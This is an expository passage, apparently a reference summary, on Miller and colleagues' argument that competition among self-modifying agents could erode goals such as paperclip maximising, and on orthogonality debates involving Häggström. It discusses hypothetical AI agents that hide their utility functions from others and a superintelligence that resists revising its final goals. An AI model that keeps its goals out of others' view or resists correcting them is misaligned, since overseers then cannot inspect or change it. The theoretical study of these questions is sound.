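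Miller and colleagues expect a former paperclip maximiser to keep some weight on paperclips, because its protective clause would forbid a rewrite that gave them up entirely. But under their second condition, an agent would die if its clause made it even slightly less trustworthy than its neighbours. Competition might therefore eliminate the clause, and then the remaining weight on paperclips. They also mention agents that lose a goal for other reasons, such as one that wants to send as many souls as possible to heaven and discovers that heaven doesn't exist.

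### Whether the agents would become alike

If one utility function were best for gaining resources, all the survivors might end up with nearly the same one. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. The best function near a black hole may differ from the best one in empty space, although a single, more general function could specify what to want in each place. Agents that came to share goals might also cooperate more easily, which would weaken the competition that had made them alike.

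Even in a single environment, the best utility function may depend on which functions the other agents have. In Miller and colleagues' example, an Aggressive agent does best against a Passive one, but two Aggressive agents waste their resources fighting. In the $80 game, where Aggressive agents demand $80, the population is stable when 60% are Aggressive, and both types then average $32. If the Aggressive share rose to 70%, Aggressive agents would average $24 and Passive ones $29, so competition would make Passive agents more common again and both types would survive.

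*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) found some convergence among AI coding agents, but only in performance. The researchers gave agents different sets of values and compared their scores on a programming benchmark. When the agents could revise their values, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores was a third as large as with fixed values. The revised value statements became longer and more specific to the task. The agents didn't have to win one another's trust, so the experiment doesn't test Miller and colleagues' mechanism.

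### Whether intelligence limits goals

Miller and colleagues reject the strong orthogonality thesis because an agent's goals may depend on its intelligence. They don't dispute a weaker version, that more or less every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in some environment, though not necessarily in every one.

This dependence doesn't by itself make any combination impossible. A highly intelligent paperclip maximiser might live among powerful neighbours and keep its utility function because it can't edit the function, or because nobody else can see it. To refute the strong thesis, Miller and colleagues need an environment where such an agent could not last. Their four conditions describe such an environment, provided that an agent can gain others' trust only through its utility function. The villain with the neuroscanner, who kills anyone with the wrong function, is a simpler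 case.

A sufficiently intelligent agent might also become updateless instead of rewriting its utility function. Greater intelligence would then change how it makes decisions without changing what it wants. Miller and colleagues say the choice of decision theory probably matters for cases such as blackmail, but they leave that question aside.

Other critics reject orthogonality for reasons unrelated to rivals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't be wholly separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to expect evolved minds to have certain values, but it doesn't rule out designing a mind without them.

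The philosophers Müller and Cannon question the claim that a superintelligent system would never revise its goals on reflection. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* by separating final goals from the instrumental goals that serve them. He expects such a system to reconsider its instrumental goals often but to be very reluctant to revise its final ones. This is compatible with his paper with Miller and Yampolskiy, in which an agent changes its final goal only when doing so serves the final goal it already has.
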